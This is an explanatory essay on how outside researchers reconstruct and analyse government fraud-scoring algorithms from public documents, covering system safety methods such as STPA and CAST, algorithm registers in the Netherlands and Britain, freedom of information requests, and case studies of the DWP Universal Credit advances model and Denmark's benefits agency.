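# Studying Government AI from Public Documents: Desk Research and System-Theoretic Safety Analysis

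## What does it mean to study a government AI system from the outside?

Government bodies use algorithms, some of them built with machine learning, to assess benefit claims, to pick people for investigation and to support other decisions about citizens. They often publish little about how these programs work or how frequently they go wrong. Outside researchers then try to reconstruct the system from whatever documents they can get. Some analyse the reconstruction with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with finding and controlling hazards and was first developed for missiles and aircraft.

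Suppose a welfare agency ranks the recipients of a benefit by how likely they are to have claimed it wrongly, and its investigators work down the list from the top. Someone near the top may get a home visit, have to hand over bank statements or have a payment stopped. Outsiders know only that a "risk score" exists, from one sentence in an annual report. They can still reasonably ask whether the system is safe for the people on the list, but it is hard to tell which parts of the answer they can find in documents and which parts require access to the system or the people who run it.

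### What outsiders may not know

An undocumented system may lack documents on any of several layers.

| Layer | What an outsider would want to know about the benefit score |
|---|---|
| Existence | Does the agency run a score at all, and since when? |
| Purpose | Does the score predict deliberate fraud, honest mistakes or any overpayment? |
| Input data | Which facts about a person count, and which databases do they come from? |
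| Model and code | How do those facts turn into a number, and where is the cut-off? |
| Error rates | How many people near the top of the list did nothing wrong, and does that differ between groups? |
| Use by staff | Do caseworkers see the reasons for a score, and can they set it aside? |

A government can disclose some parts of an AI system without disclosing others. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the Dutch case of SyRI (System Risk Indication), which produced risk profiles to detect fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI had its own legislation, so its existence and purpose were public. But when The Hague District Court ruled the system unlawful in 2020, it found that the legislation gave no information on which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk.

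Even if an agency publishes its source code, outsiders may not know the system's error rate, because calculating it requires comparing the scores with what investigators later found. The agency itself may have only some of the data for this comparison. If it never investigates people with low scores, it has no record of how many of those scores were wrong.

### Desk research and its neighbours

Desk research relies on existing documents and data, without access to the system or new interviews. It can include freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal requests for a public body to release records it holds, because those records already exist.

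An auditor with access to the agency's data and logs can do more than a desk researcher, such as recompute an error rate instead of quoting one. In an interview study, researchers ask caseworkers or developers how things work in practice, and may hear about workarounds that aren't in any manual. In black-box testing, researchers send chosen inputs to a system and compare the outputs without looking inside, for instance by submitting the same file twice with only the nationality changed. They need a way to submit inputs, which a public chatbot provides but a score that an agency runs on its own records normally does not. A desk researcher can read and cite other people's audits, interviews and tests, but cannot repeat them or ask further questions.

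How much the lack of inside access matters depends on the study's purpose. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied one of the system safety methods to three AI systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automated insulin doser and text-to-image generators. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Even the sepsis study, which involved the least contact, began with a meeting with the developer and a data scientist. The team chose its cases partly for this access and calls insight into design decisions and development processes "essential" for such an analysis. This is a serious objection to doing the same work from documents alone, especially when the aim is to help developers build a safer product, as it was there. Desk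 research can get further when the question is only whether the rules give a wrongly flagged person any way to correct the record.

### STAMP and its two methods

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the accident model behind both methods that outside researchers borrow, STPA and CAST. An accident model is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. Older models mostly assume a chain of events in which a part breaks or a person errs. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) proposes explaining accidents by inadequate control of a system, whether or not a part has broken. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system. For example, an engineer can examine a valve to establish its reliability, the probability that it behaves as specified, but it is meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant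 around it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, which worked as designed and disabled the cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

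Something similar can happen with a predictive model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

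STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the STAMP method for finding how a system could cause harm. The analyst starts from the outcomes to prevent and works back through the commands and information flows that could produce them. Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook mainly for people who are building something, and they advise starting before the main design decisions. An early example by Leveson (2003), on a public water system, also used STPA to drive the design rather than to evaluate an existing system. Outside researchers instead apply the method to a system that somebody else finished years ago. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that traditional methods found, and many more. This claim calls for a little caution because, for some of these comparisons, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STAMP workshops.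 Comparisons between engineering methods are also weak evidence for how well STPA works on a half-documented welfare system.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP method for explaining harm that has already happened. For each component, the analyst identifies its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the contextual reasons for them and the mistaken beliefs that contributed, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. A desk researcher can often find the responsibilities and actions in laws and case files. The reasons and beliefs are harder to find, and will be available only where a court, a parliamentary committee or a journalist has already asked about them. Yet finding them is the purpose of the analysis. Leveson complains that many ordinary accident investigations stop once they reach someone suitable to blame, before anyone has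 worked out why that person's action seemed sensible at the time.

Both methods share a small vocabulary, which can be illustrated by a centrally heated house left empty in January while the family is away. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as burst pipes and a flooded kitchen. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, here a house that is too cold inside. The frost outdoors is an unfavourable condition rather than a hazard, because nobody in the house controls the weather. The controller is the person, organisation or program that issues commands, here the thermostat. Its control action is to switch the boiler on or off. Feedback is the information the controller receives, here the temperature sensor's reading. The process model is the controller's belief about the state of the thing it controls, which for a thermostat is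 a stored number.

Now suppose someone leaves a lamp on under the sensor. The sensor reads 21 degrees, so the boiler stays off and the pipes at the far end of the house freeze. The sensor measured correctly and the thermostat followed its rule, but its process model did not match the temperature in the rest of the house.

In the welfare agency, the caseworker is a controller and stopping a payment is a control action. The loss is a household wrongly going without money it lives on, and appeals might provide feedback. The score shapes what the caseworker believes about the household. Leveson argued in 2004 that engineering software that aids decisions controls the process indirectly, and that its errors can still lead to accidents. The same argument applies to an agency's possible defence that the score is only advice and a human decides.

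### From crash reports to risk scores

Safety researchers analysed systems from documents long before anyone applied these methods to government algorithms. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 journal studies, published between 1990 and mid-2018, that used one of four systems-thinking methods to explain accidents. Only six used CAST, of which four drew on official reports, one drew on a user-edited web page, and one had no stated source. Another 20 used AcciMap, an older method that maps contributing decisions from government level down to equipment. Of these, 18 drew on official investigation or inquiry reports and two on incident databases.

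The AcciMap studies with comparable levels found an average of 13.4 contributing factors among physical processes and the actions of people on the spot, but only 3.2 in government policy and budgeting. Hulme and colleagues think this difference most likely reflects the information analysts had, not how accidents happen. Studies of government algorithms could easily find more factors at the policy level instead, because statutes and policy papers are public while a caseworker's daily work is not. The accident researchers could also usually draw on evidence that official investigators had already gathered about the accident itself. A benefit score may never get such an investigation, which leaves the researcher with documents that people wrote for other purposes.

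Dobbe's 2022 chapter did much to extend accident analysis to AI by applying seven lessons from Leveson's work. One of its examples is a model that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model's outputs until they satisfy some measure of fairness, but police using their own discretion may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests can become the data for the next model. An analyst who looks only at the model will miss this loop. Dobbe concludes that a hazard analysis has to include the setting where people use the system, those it affects and the institutions around it.

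Dobbe also sets out four conditions for control, which go back to early systems theory. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. (Dobbe calls the whole scheme a "process model", but Leveson uses the term only for the controller's model of the process.) He finds that all four were inadequate in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In the chapter, Dobbe argues from examples and from the record of other industries. He does not test whether system safety methods find more hazards in AI systems than other approaches, and he calls it naive to think that they transfer straightforwardly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, makes the same general argument.

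STPA and CAST suit desk research because an outsider can draw their central diagram, the control structure, without seeing any code. The diagram shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. It shows functions, so the score can be a single box. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analysis can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Kroll and colleagues go further and deliberately leave the technical architecture of AI systems unspecified, because they hold that one can reason about risk at system level without it. An outsider can therefore draw the minister, the agency, the caseworker, the score and the recipient, and ask whether the people who maintain the score ever learn of a successful appeal.

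Such a diagram can also look more certain than its sources justify. Of the six CAST studies in the 2019 review, the one that identified the most control flaws relied on a user-edited web page. It examined a train collision in Zibo, China, that killed 72 people, and identified 71 flaws, 11 of which concerned what the people involved believed. The study with the second-highest count, 65, gave no source, and the one with the lowest, 14, used an official report on a medication error. Six studies of very different accidents cannot show that weak sources inflate the count, but weak sources clearly did not prevent an analysis that looked thorough.

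Dobbe also worries that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships", and he thinks analysts should make this explicit. An outsider's diagram of an agency can redraw or solidify these relationships by accident if it copies the official chain of command and leaves out the people who actually make decisions.

The arrows in a control structure also mean less when an outsider draws them. For Leveson and Thomas, an arrow means that the design includes, or will include, a channel for a command or for feedback. They warn that it does not show that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback arrives. An outsider's arrow means only that some document mentions a channel. If there is no arrow from the appeals office to the developers of the score, the agency may have a dangerous gap in its feedback, or the researcher may not have found the memo that mentions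 the channel, and the diagram doesn't show which.

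## What do official registers show, and what do they leave out?

A researcher drawing such a diagram will usually look first for an algorithm register, a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms or AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* by Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026). The agency that runs a system typically writes its entry, and nobody outside the agency has to verify it.

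### Who must publish, and what

The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in 2022 and takes entries from every level of government, from ministries to small municipalities. No law obliges anyone to use it. When parliament asked about making registration a legal duty, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) replied that it was too early. Ministries had instead promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. A planning note from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs describes three categories: high-risk AI (A), "impactful" algorithms (B), and whatever an organisation publishes for other reasons (C). The ministry counted two of its own algorithms in category A, ten in B and nine in C.

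An entry in the Dutch register has four parts: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Peljto and colleagues point out that it has no separate field for training data. One free-text box covers both the data developers used to build a model and the data it processes every day, so an outsider often can't tell which an agency is describing.

Britain's central government has had to use a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), since February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this requirement to government departments and to arm's-length bodies that deal with the public, such as the prison service. They must publish a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions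 about people. This includes a score that only sorts cases for a human to decide. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part. In its *Response* to an FOI request in 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed only two records from police forces.

A department that ignores the duty faces few consequences. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the British records as self-reported and unverified, with no penalty for leaving one out. Officials ask about the ATRS when a department seeks approval for some kinds of spending, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* says that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection. In China, by contrast, companies must submit detailed technical material and get approval before they launch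 a public-facing service, but the public sees only a short summary in a downloadable Word file.

In the United States, federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, and Canada launched its first federal register in November 2025. Australia requires less detail. Since February 2025, each agency in scope has had to publish a statement outlining its use of AI, so a researcher looking into a particular benefit score may find only a paragraph about the whole agency.

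The EU's AI Act adds a database of high-risk AI systems, which will be public except for a closed section on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Even the public part will be a poor substitute for a national register. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), a statement by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives two reasons. The database focuses on products that providers put on the market, whereas a register covers what an agency uses. It also leaves out simple decision rules that contain no AI, although agencies use such rules to award and reclaim benefits. Some statistical scores may be excluded as well. An agency could build a workable fraud score with logistic regression, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, as Peljto and colleagues report, give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods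 that are not AI.

### How much of government the registers cover

The Netherlands Court of Audit published the most quoted coverage figure in October 2024. It had asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the Algorithm Register.

Not all of the other 411 systems necessarily belonged in the register. The organisations had already stopped using 141 of the 433 systems and described 167 as experiments. Excluding both groups leaves roughly 125. Even if all 22 registered systems were among these, the register would cover less than a fifth of them. Some of the missing systems will also have been internal tools that nobody expected to see there, since about two-thirds of all 433 mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. Coverage was low on any reasonable count, but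 the 5% figure overstates the problem.

The register has grown a lot since. It held 675 descriptions on 1 January 2025, and the Dutch government's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 on 5 June 2026, with 513 affiliated organisations. The new total isn't comparable with the Court of Audit's earlier count of 433, which covered AI systems at 70 organisations, because the register also includes rule-based algorithms and hundreds of municipal entries.

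The newer figures that can be compared with a known total show which public bodies take part. In July 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that more than half of the municipalities and more than three-quarters of the independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. On the June 2026 dashboard Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht 45. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda hadn't joined. When a city has no entries, an outsider can't tell whether it has no relevant algorithms or has never made a list of them. The second is quite possible, because *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), a study by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, found poor inventories even at the ten largest municipalities.

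An agency that reports full coverage has usually drawn up the list of algorithms itself. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs told parliament in 2025 that the SVB, which pays state pensions, had published every category A and B algorithm it knew of. At the Inlichtingenbureau, another body under the ministry, the number of algorithms had fallen from 25 to 16 within a year, partly because the bureau had ended a service. A drop like this can raise the coverage rate even if no new entries are published.

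The British numbers have the same weakness. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation maps its own tools and then writes records for those it considers in scope. The service had published 59 records by May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125 in April 2026, and the live GOV.UK page *Document type* has since shown 155. According to the OECD article, departments met their target of publishing records for all in-scope tools by the end of 2025. The target covered only the tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it left out their arm's-length bodies. Nobody has published an independent count of British tools like the one the Court of Audit made for the Netherlands.

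The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps its own Tracking Automated Government register, which provides a rough check on the official one. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) cites the 2024 edition of the charity's register when it states that the government had used at least 55 automated systems. The official repository had only about six records in the spring of 2024, since 53 of the 59 it held a year later were new. The charity's list also includes tools that central government doesn't run, such as software that predicts which social housing tenants will fall behind on rent, so the gap between 55 and six exaggerates what departments had failed to publish. Even so, anyone who looked only at the official list at that time would have missed most of what was already publicly known.

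The published systems were few, and Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued in *Dutch Comfort* (2022) that they were not a fair sample either. According to Peljto and colleagues, they found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They warned of "ethics theater", visible measures with little substance that create a false sense of oversight. The criticism fits Amsterdam's entries on parking control and on sorting complaints about public space. It fits less well with the register's third entry, a model that selected people for investigation by estimating who was illegally renting out a home to tourists. The registers have also grown enormously since. Still, a researcher shouldn't treat registered systems as typical of unregistered ones.

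### One record, field by field

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. It published an ATRS record for the model on 16 December 2025. The record is about the closest real example to the imaginary benefit score described earlier. The table shows what DWP entered and what an analyst could do with it.

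| Field | What DWP entered | Use in a reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, whose head is responsible; no outside supplier | Names a controller above the model |
| Purpose | Assess requests for fraud risk before payment | Gives the intended function |
| Human role | An employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it | Gives the decision path and the control action |
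| Input | "Real-time UC claim data" | Supports an arrow in the diagram but identifies no variable |
| Output | Probability that an advance is fraudulent | Leaves the cut-off for "high risk" unknown |
| Appeals | The ordinary route, with nothing specific to the model | Suggests a place to look for feedback |
| Performance | About three times as effective as a random control group | Gives a comparison but no error rate |
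| Retraining | After a significant drop in performance or a finding of statistical disparities | Gives a feedback channel, without dates |
| Scale of use, architecture, model name, version, datasets | Withheld | None |

The most useful field describes the human role. DWP writes that the employee sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made the referral. It also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral doesn't necessarily mean the model found anything suspicious. These measures guard against staff simply deferring to a score. How well they work depends on the share of referrals that come from the control group, which DWP doesn't give. If only one in fifty does, an experienced employee may reasonably assume that the model flagged the request.

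The performance figure doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. Suppose staff find fraud in 2% of randomly chosen requests. If the model is three times as effective, they would find it in 6% of the requests it flags, and 94% of the flagged people would have done nothing wrong. If the random rate were 20%, only 40% of them would be innocent. DWP estimates fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, but that isn't enough to work out the error rate, because the range is very wide and the estimate measures money rather than the number of requests.

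DWP also says the model learned from "historic Advances outcome data". Presumably, at least some of those outcomes came from earlier staff decisions. If an employee wrongly declines a request and the claimant gives up, the refusal could enter the next training set as a case of fraud. An analyst has reason to suspect this feedback loop, but the record doesn't include the information needed to check for it.

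On fairness, the record mostly links to another document. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025, divides the share of one group of claimants that the model flags by the share it flags in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means parity, and DWP calls anything outside 0.80 to 1.25 notable. The assessment then uses the same kind of ratio to compare the share of each group's flagged requests that staff refused. If the model flags a group more often and staff also refuse a larger share of that group's flagged requests, DWP takes this as a sign that the model is working.

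By that test, the model was not working well for everyone. It was more likely to flag people who weren't UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to refuse them afterwards. It also flagged some age groups more often, although those flags proved right less often. DWP concluded that the model was less effective than expected and promised to retrain it. DWP could measure only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The staff decisions used to judge the model could also contain errors.

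In the December record, DWP repeats the assessment's conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but readers must follow the link to find the disparities. DWP also withholds the model's version, so outsiders can't tell whether the promised retraining had happened by then or whether the 2024/25 performance figure still applies to the model in use.

The record omits the error rate, the cut-off and the rate at which staff overrule the model. Other records have different gaps. Pi and colleagues examined a 2022 record for a tool that two English police forces planned to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. The forces listed 46 risk factors, far more detail on inputs than DWP gives. They also promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 nobody had added the assessment or updated the record, and only other sources showed that the forces had put the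 tool on hold.

Register entries can also appear late. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* described DWP's accounts of July 2022 as the first confirmation, as far as the charity knew, that the department used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. A parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) shows that DWP was still finalising its records in April 2025. The register entry appeared more than three years after the accounts.

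### Why fields stay empty

DWP withheld 17 fields, all under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The ATRS policy allows this, because officials may omit from a published record whatever they would redact if someone requested the full record under FOI law. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists harm to law enforcement and "gaming" among the reasons for withholding information. In the rare cases where officials would refuse even to confirm that a tool exists, they should publish no record.

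Officials have a sensible reason to withhold some details, since a person who knows exactly which answers trigger a fraud check can change those answers. Two officials of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), a regulator with 15 algorithms in the Dutch register, make this argument in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). The ACM uses some of its algorithms to detect problems in markets, and companies that knew its sources and methods could undermine its oversight. It therefore describes how a sensitive algorithm works technically but leaves out those sources and methods. British policy similarly recommends a vaguer description rather than none.

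This reasoning justifies some of DWP's 17 blanks better than others. Details of the datasets and architecture could plausibly help a fraudster, but it is much harder to see how a claimant could exploit a version number or the number of requests the model scores in a year. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that the department once withheld details of a fairness analysis of this model because they might help fraudsters understand it. DWP then published the July 2025 assessment, with results by age and nationality. It may have found a way to present them safely, or the original fear may have been exaggerated. Either way, whether disclosure would help fraudsters should be judged separately for each field.

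Some fields are empty for less strategic reasons. In one live Dutch government entry for an "impactful" algorithm in current use, the impact assessment field reads "Field not filled in". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of registered algorithms. (The Court of Audit's separate 5% figure was the share of AI systems that had an entry at all.) Agencies also can't publish information they don't have. The Court of Audit reported that for 35% of the AI systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, in some cases because the organisation had never set a goal.

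The Court of Audit also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. High-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under the AI Act, which take time and money, and each organisation makes the first judgement about its own system. In the Netherlands that judgement also influences whether a system belongs in the register, so a lenient classification saves work and can also keep the system out of the register. Most of the 433 systems were labelled "minimal risk". Many probably deserved the label, since many were transcription tools and the like, and the court did not show that any organisation had acted on the incentive. But for more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had never weighed the opportunities against the risks, which makes it hard to put much trust in the labels.

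### Do registers work?

Early research suggests that registers are more useful to some people than to others. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, looks at the statements from the reader's side. It reports that their quality varies greatly and that very few agencies provided a clear, direct link to them. The researchers could find no statement for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy requiring them. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, considers those 30 out of scope. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement, so the researchers recommend an explicit list of the bodies bound by the policy and one central place for all statements.

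In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the service evaluated how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust, but it gives no results. A safety analyst would rather know whether the records are correct, since a well-written record might lead a reader to trust a system more than its error rate justifies.

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees came from public organisations that fill in registers, and others from the oversight bodies and watchdogs that might use them. She found that organisations disclose selectively and that the watchdogs and oversight bodies don't find the registers useful. But she also found what she calls a potential disciplining effect on the organisations themselves. To fill in an entry, a civil servant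 has to ask what the algorithm is for, which law permits it and how the organisation handles the risks, perhaps for the first time. She concludes that registers are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

The finding rests on interviews, and officials have an obvious reason to say that their paperwork made them more careful. Nieuwenhuizen doesn't measure whether any algorithm became safer. Still, the ACM's account fits hers. Its officials say that registration forced them to decide what counts as an algorithm and led them to update and expand the authority's internal register. The authority publishes the most important algorithms, some of them in broad terms, and keeps the fuller list internal.

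## How do researchers get information that no register holds?

A regulator like the ACM keeps a fuller list of algorithms internally, and because that list is a government record, outsiders can request it under freedom of information law. They can also request design documents, test results and instructions to caseworkers. Other documents become public through contracts, court cases, public inquiries and leaks. These routes can take weeks or years, and people with a stake in the system wrote or selected much of the material.

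### Freedom of information requests

In 2021 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports set out to learn how European welfare agencies score people for fraud. According to its account in the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), it filed more than a hundred records requests in eight countries. The table groups the reporters' ratings of how hard each kind of document was to get and adds what a safety analyst could learn from each.

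| Difficulty | Documents | What an analyst could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | Training data | Which people and past decisions the model learned from |
| Hard | Source code; the model file that calculates scores | How a person's data becomes a score |
| Medium | Input variables; performance evaluations; technical documentation | What the score depends on and how the agency judges it |
| Easy | Caseworker handbooks; data protection impact assessments | Who acts on a score and which risks the agency acknowledges |

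Researchers may be able to draw much of a control structure from documents that are easy to obtain, since these describe who does what. To find an error rate, they usually need documents that are harder to get.

Lighthouse doesn't say what share of its requests produced code, data or only descriptions. Its reporters call the responses piecemeal, with some agencies sending technical documents without code and others sending code without documents. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Todd Feathers, a reporter at the American news site The Markup, writes that only Rotterdam provided its model file, after a year of negotiations.

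In every country, officials relied on a law enforcement exemption and on the familiar argument that disclosure would let people game the system. In the Pulitzer Center article, the reporters call the gaming argument baseless for the algorithms they investigated, partly because nobody can lower their score by changing their age. This reasoning works for age but not for every input, as a Danish model described below shows.

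Lighthouse lost months to badly phrased requests. Its reporters later began by asking the press office whether the agency used machine learning and what the system was called. If the agency seemed unwilling, they requested technical documents first and the code later. A broad request gives officials a procedural reason to delay, while a series of narrow ones leaves the researcher with something to publish even if the agency refuses the code.

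Amnesty International's *Template Request for Information on the [X] Algorithm(s) Decision Making System*, released in December 2025, asks for far more at once. Its first annex covers the legal basis, the tender, every variable, a log of model versions, impact assessments and staff training. It also asks how easily a caseworker can depart from the system's proposal. The second annex asks how many people receive the benefit, how many the model flags, how many flagged cases are investigated and how those cases end, all broken down by gender, income, nationality and ethnicity.

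A researcher could use these counts to compare how often a model flags each group and how often those flags are right. Suppose a model flags 300 of 10,000 citizens and 90 of 1,000 non-citizens, and investigators confirm a problem in 60 and 9 of those cases. The model then flags non-citizens three times as often (9% against 3%), but its flags are right half as often (10% against 20%). The template's questions are samples to adapt, so a researcher facing a reluctant agency could send them in parts, as Lighthouse did.

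### Denmark's benefits agency

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) paid about 241 billion kroner in pensions, child benefits, maternity pay and other payments to some 2.4 million people in 2021. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines how UDK searches for fraud. The research ran from May 2022 to April 2024. *How We Did It*, the Amnesty team's account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), divides the research into three stages.

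The first stage, until April 2023, was mostly desk research. The team read the laws on UDK and earlier work by the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Lighthouse and the research group AlgorithmWatch. Lighthouse also shared documents about the algorithms. (The team held nine meetings with academics, journalists and civil society leaders too, so this was not desk research in the strict sense.)

Published sources already showed that UDK may by law merge government registers on residence, family, housing and income to look for fraud, without the consent of the people in them. Earlier research had also reported that UDK used about 60 models as of 2019. Published facts can become outdated, however, and Amnesty International was still relying on this figure five years later. The published sources also lacked a current account of who supervised the models and how UDK tested them.

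In the second stage, from September 2023 to January 2024, the team held 34 interviews and two focus groups. The interviews changed the team's understanding of who controls the system. UDK is formally under a board of directors, which the Ministry of Employment supervises, but in practice a pension company, ATP, supplies all of UDK's staff and IT, designs the fraud models with private firms and writes its own data protection guidelines. Officials told Amnesty International that the board "can't really do much about that". In reply to an FOI request, the ministry wrote that it had no power to instruct UDK.

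The ministry's labour market agency rejected the conclusion that oversight was inadequate. It pointed out that the board reports on data protection every year and that parliament can ask for information at any time. Both sides could draw the same control structure, with an annual report going up to the ministry, but they disagree about whether an annual report is enough feedback to control models that flag people throughout the year.

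The interviews with people on benefits are harder to generalise from. The team recruited participants through disability and minority organisations and struggled to find people willing to talk, because many feared a backlash from the authorities. One person compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun". Researchers can use such interviews to learn how an investigation affects someone, but not to estimate how many people are investigated.

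Records requests formed the third stage, although the first went out in October 2023, while interviews were still under way. Public bodies answered quickly, in 10 to 54 days according to the request dates in Amnesty International's report. But in response to the most important request, UDK sent only redacted documents on four of the reported 60 models.

Even the redacted documents contained details that no register entry is likely to include. The "fictitious employment" model, which looks for fraud in maternity benefits, was trained on only about 30 known cases. "Really single" searches for people whose circumstances look unusual for someone claiming to live alone, based on inputs such as income and home size. "Model abroad" scores the strength of a person's ties to other countries, using citizenship as one input. A fourth model looks for odd patterns of sick leave, but the redactions covered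 too much for the team to list its inputs.

UDK also removed the weights, which determine how much each input counts. But the documentation for "Really single" still included SHAP values, a standard estimate of how much each input moves a model's output. According to GIJN, these suggest that housing and residency counted heavily.

UDK said it withheld the rest because people could use it to game the model. This argument is more persuasive for the maternity model than it was for age. One input is whether someone's salary rose before the period that counts towards the benefit, and a fraudster who knew this could keep the salary flat. The argument is a weaker reason for refusing a joint audit, as UDK did in February 2024, because auditors can examine a model without publishing it.

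Amnesty International also asked for statistics on outcomes by demographic group, but UDK replied that it held no such demographic data and continually overwrote its information on high-risk cases. FOI law could not compel the release of records that didn't exist. The reply is still informative, because an agency that overwrites its old flags has lost part of the data it needs to calculate how often they were wrong.

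It also seems inconsistent with what an official said three months earlier, in January 2024. The official explained that UDK tested for fairness by checking that the models caught roughly the same share of actual fraud and error cases in each demographic group. That check requires demographic data. UDK's analysts may have used such data briefly and deleted it, or the official may have described a test that UDK only intended to run. The published material doesn't show which.

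Amnesty concludes that the system discriminates. The strongest evidence concerns the models' inputs, since a score that uses citizenship treats people differently by design. It is unknown how many people UDK wrongly investigated as a result, or whether foreigners were more often among them.

### Contracts, vendors and impact assessments

When a private company builds the system, its contract with the government can contain information that the agency's own documents leave out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, sought such contracts to study Pondera, a company whose FraudCaster software scores benefit recipients for fraud. Pondera worked with 30 agencies in eight states in 2018. For its *Screening and Scoring Spotlight*, EPIC sent more than a dozen requests to agencies in eleven states and Washington, DC. It received contracts, design documents and data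 dictionaries, which list and define the variables in the software.

These papers are useful for a safety analysis. FraudCaster can flag people on food benefits who travel 25 miles or more to shop, which anyone living far from an affordable supermarket might do. Pondera's case management program feeds investigation outcomes back into the scoring. An analyst can therefore use a document to diagram that feedback channel instead of guessing at it, and ask what happens if investigators mostly record cases the software sent them.

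Pondera doesn't publish its error rates, and the contracts did not reveal them. Some contracts required the company to deliver validation tests. Feathers reports that when EPIC asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary or confidential, and many never answered its requests. A contract can therefore show that an agency ordered a test, but not that anyone ran it or that the software passed.

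Vendors' publicity needs similar care. FAST Enterprises, which helped build a fraud detection system for unemployment benefits in Michigan, advertises that six other states use its benefits software. Feathers notes that it isn't clear whether all six use it to detect fraud. A researcher who used the customer list to map fraud algorithms might include states that have none.

There was less to find in Denmark. UDK hired ATP outside the usual procurement rules, so a researcher could not expect tender papers. NNIT, the company that develops some of the models, cited confidentiality when Amnesty International asked about its contract. ATP did disclose that it sets no data protection or human rights requirements for NNIT, explaining that NNIT doesn't carry out the fraud checks itself. This is useful to a safety analyst because it shows a missing constraint on the people who build the models.

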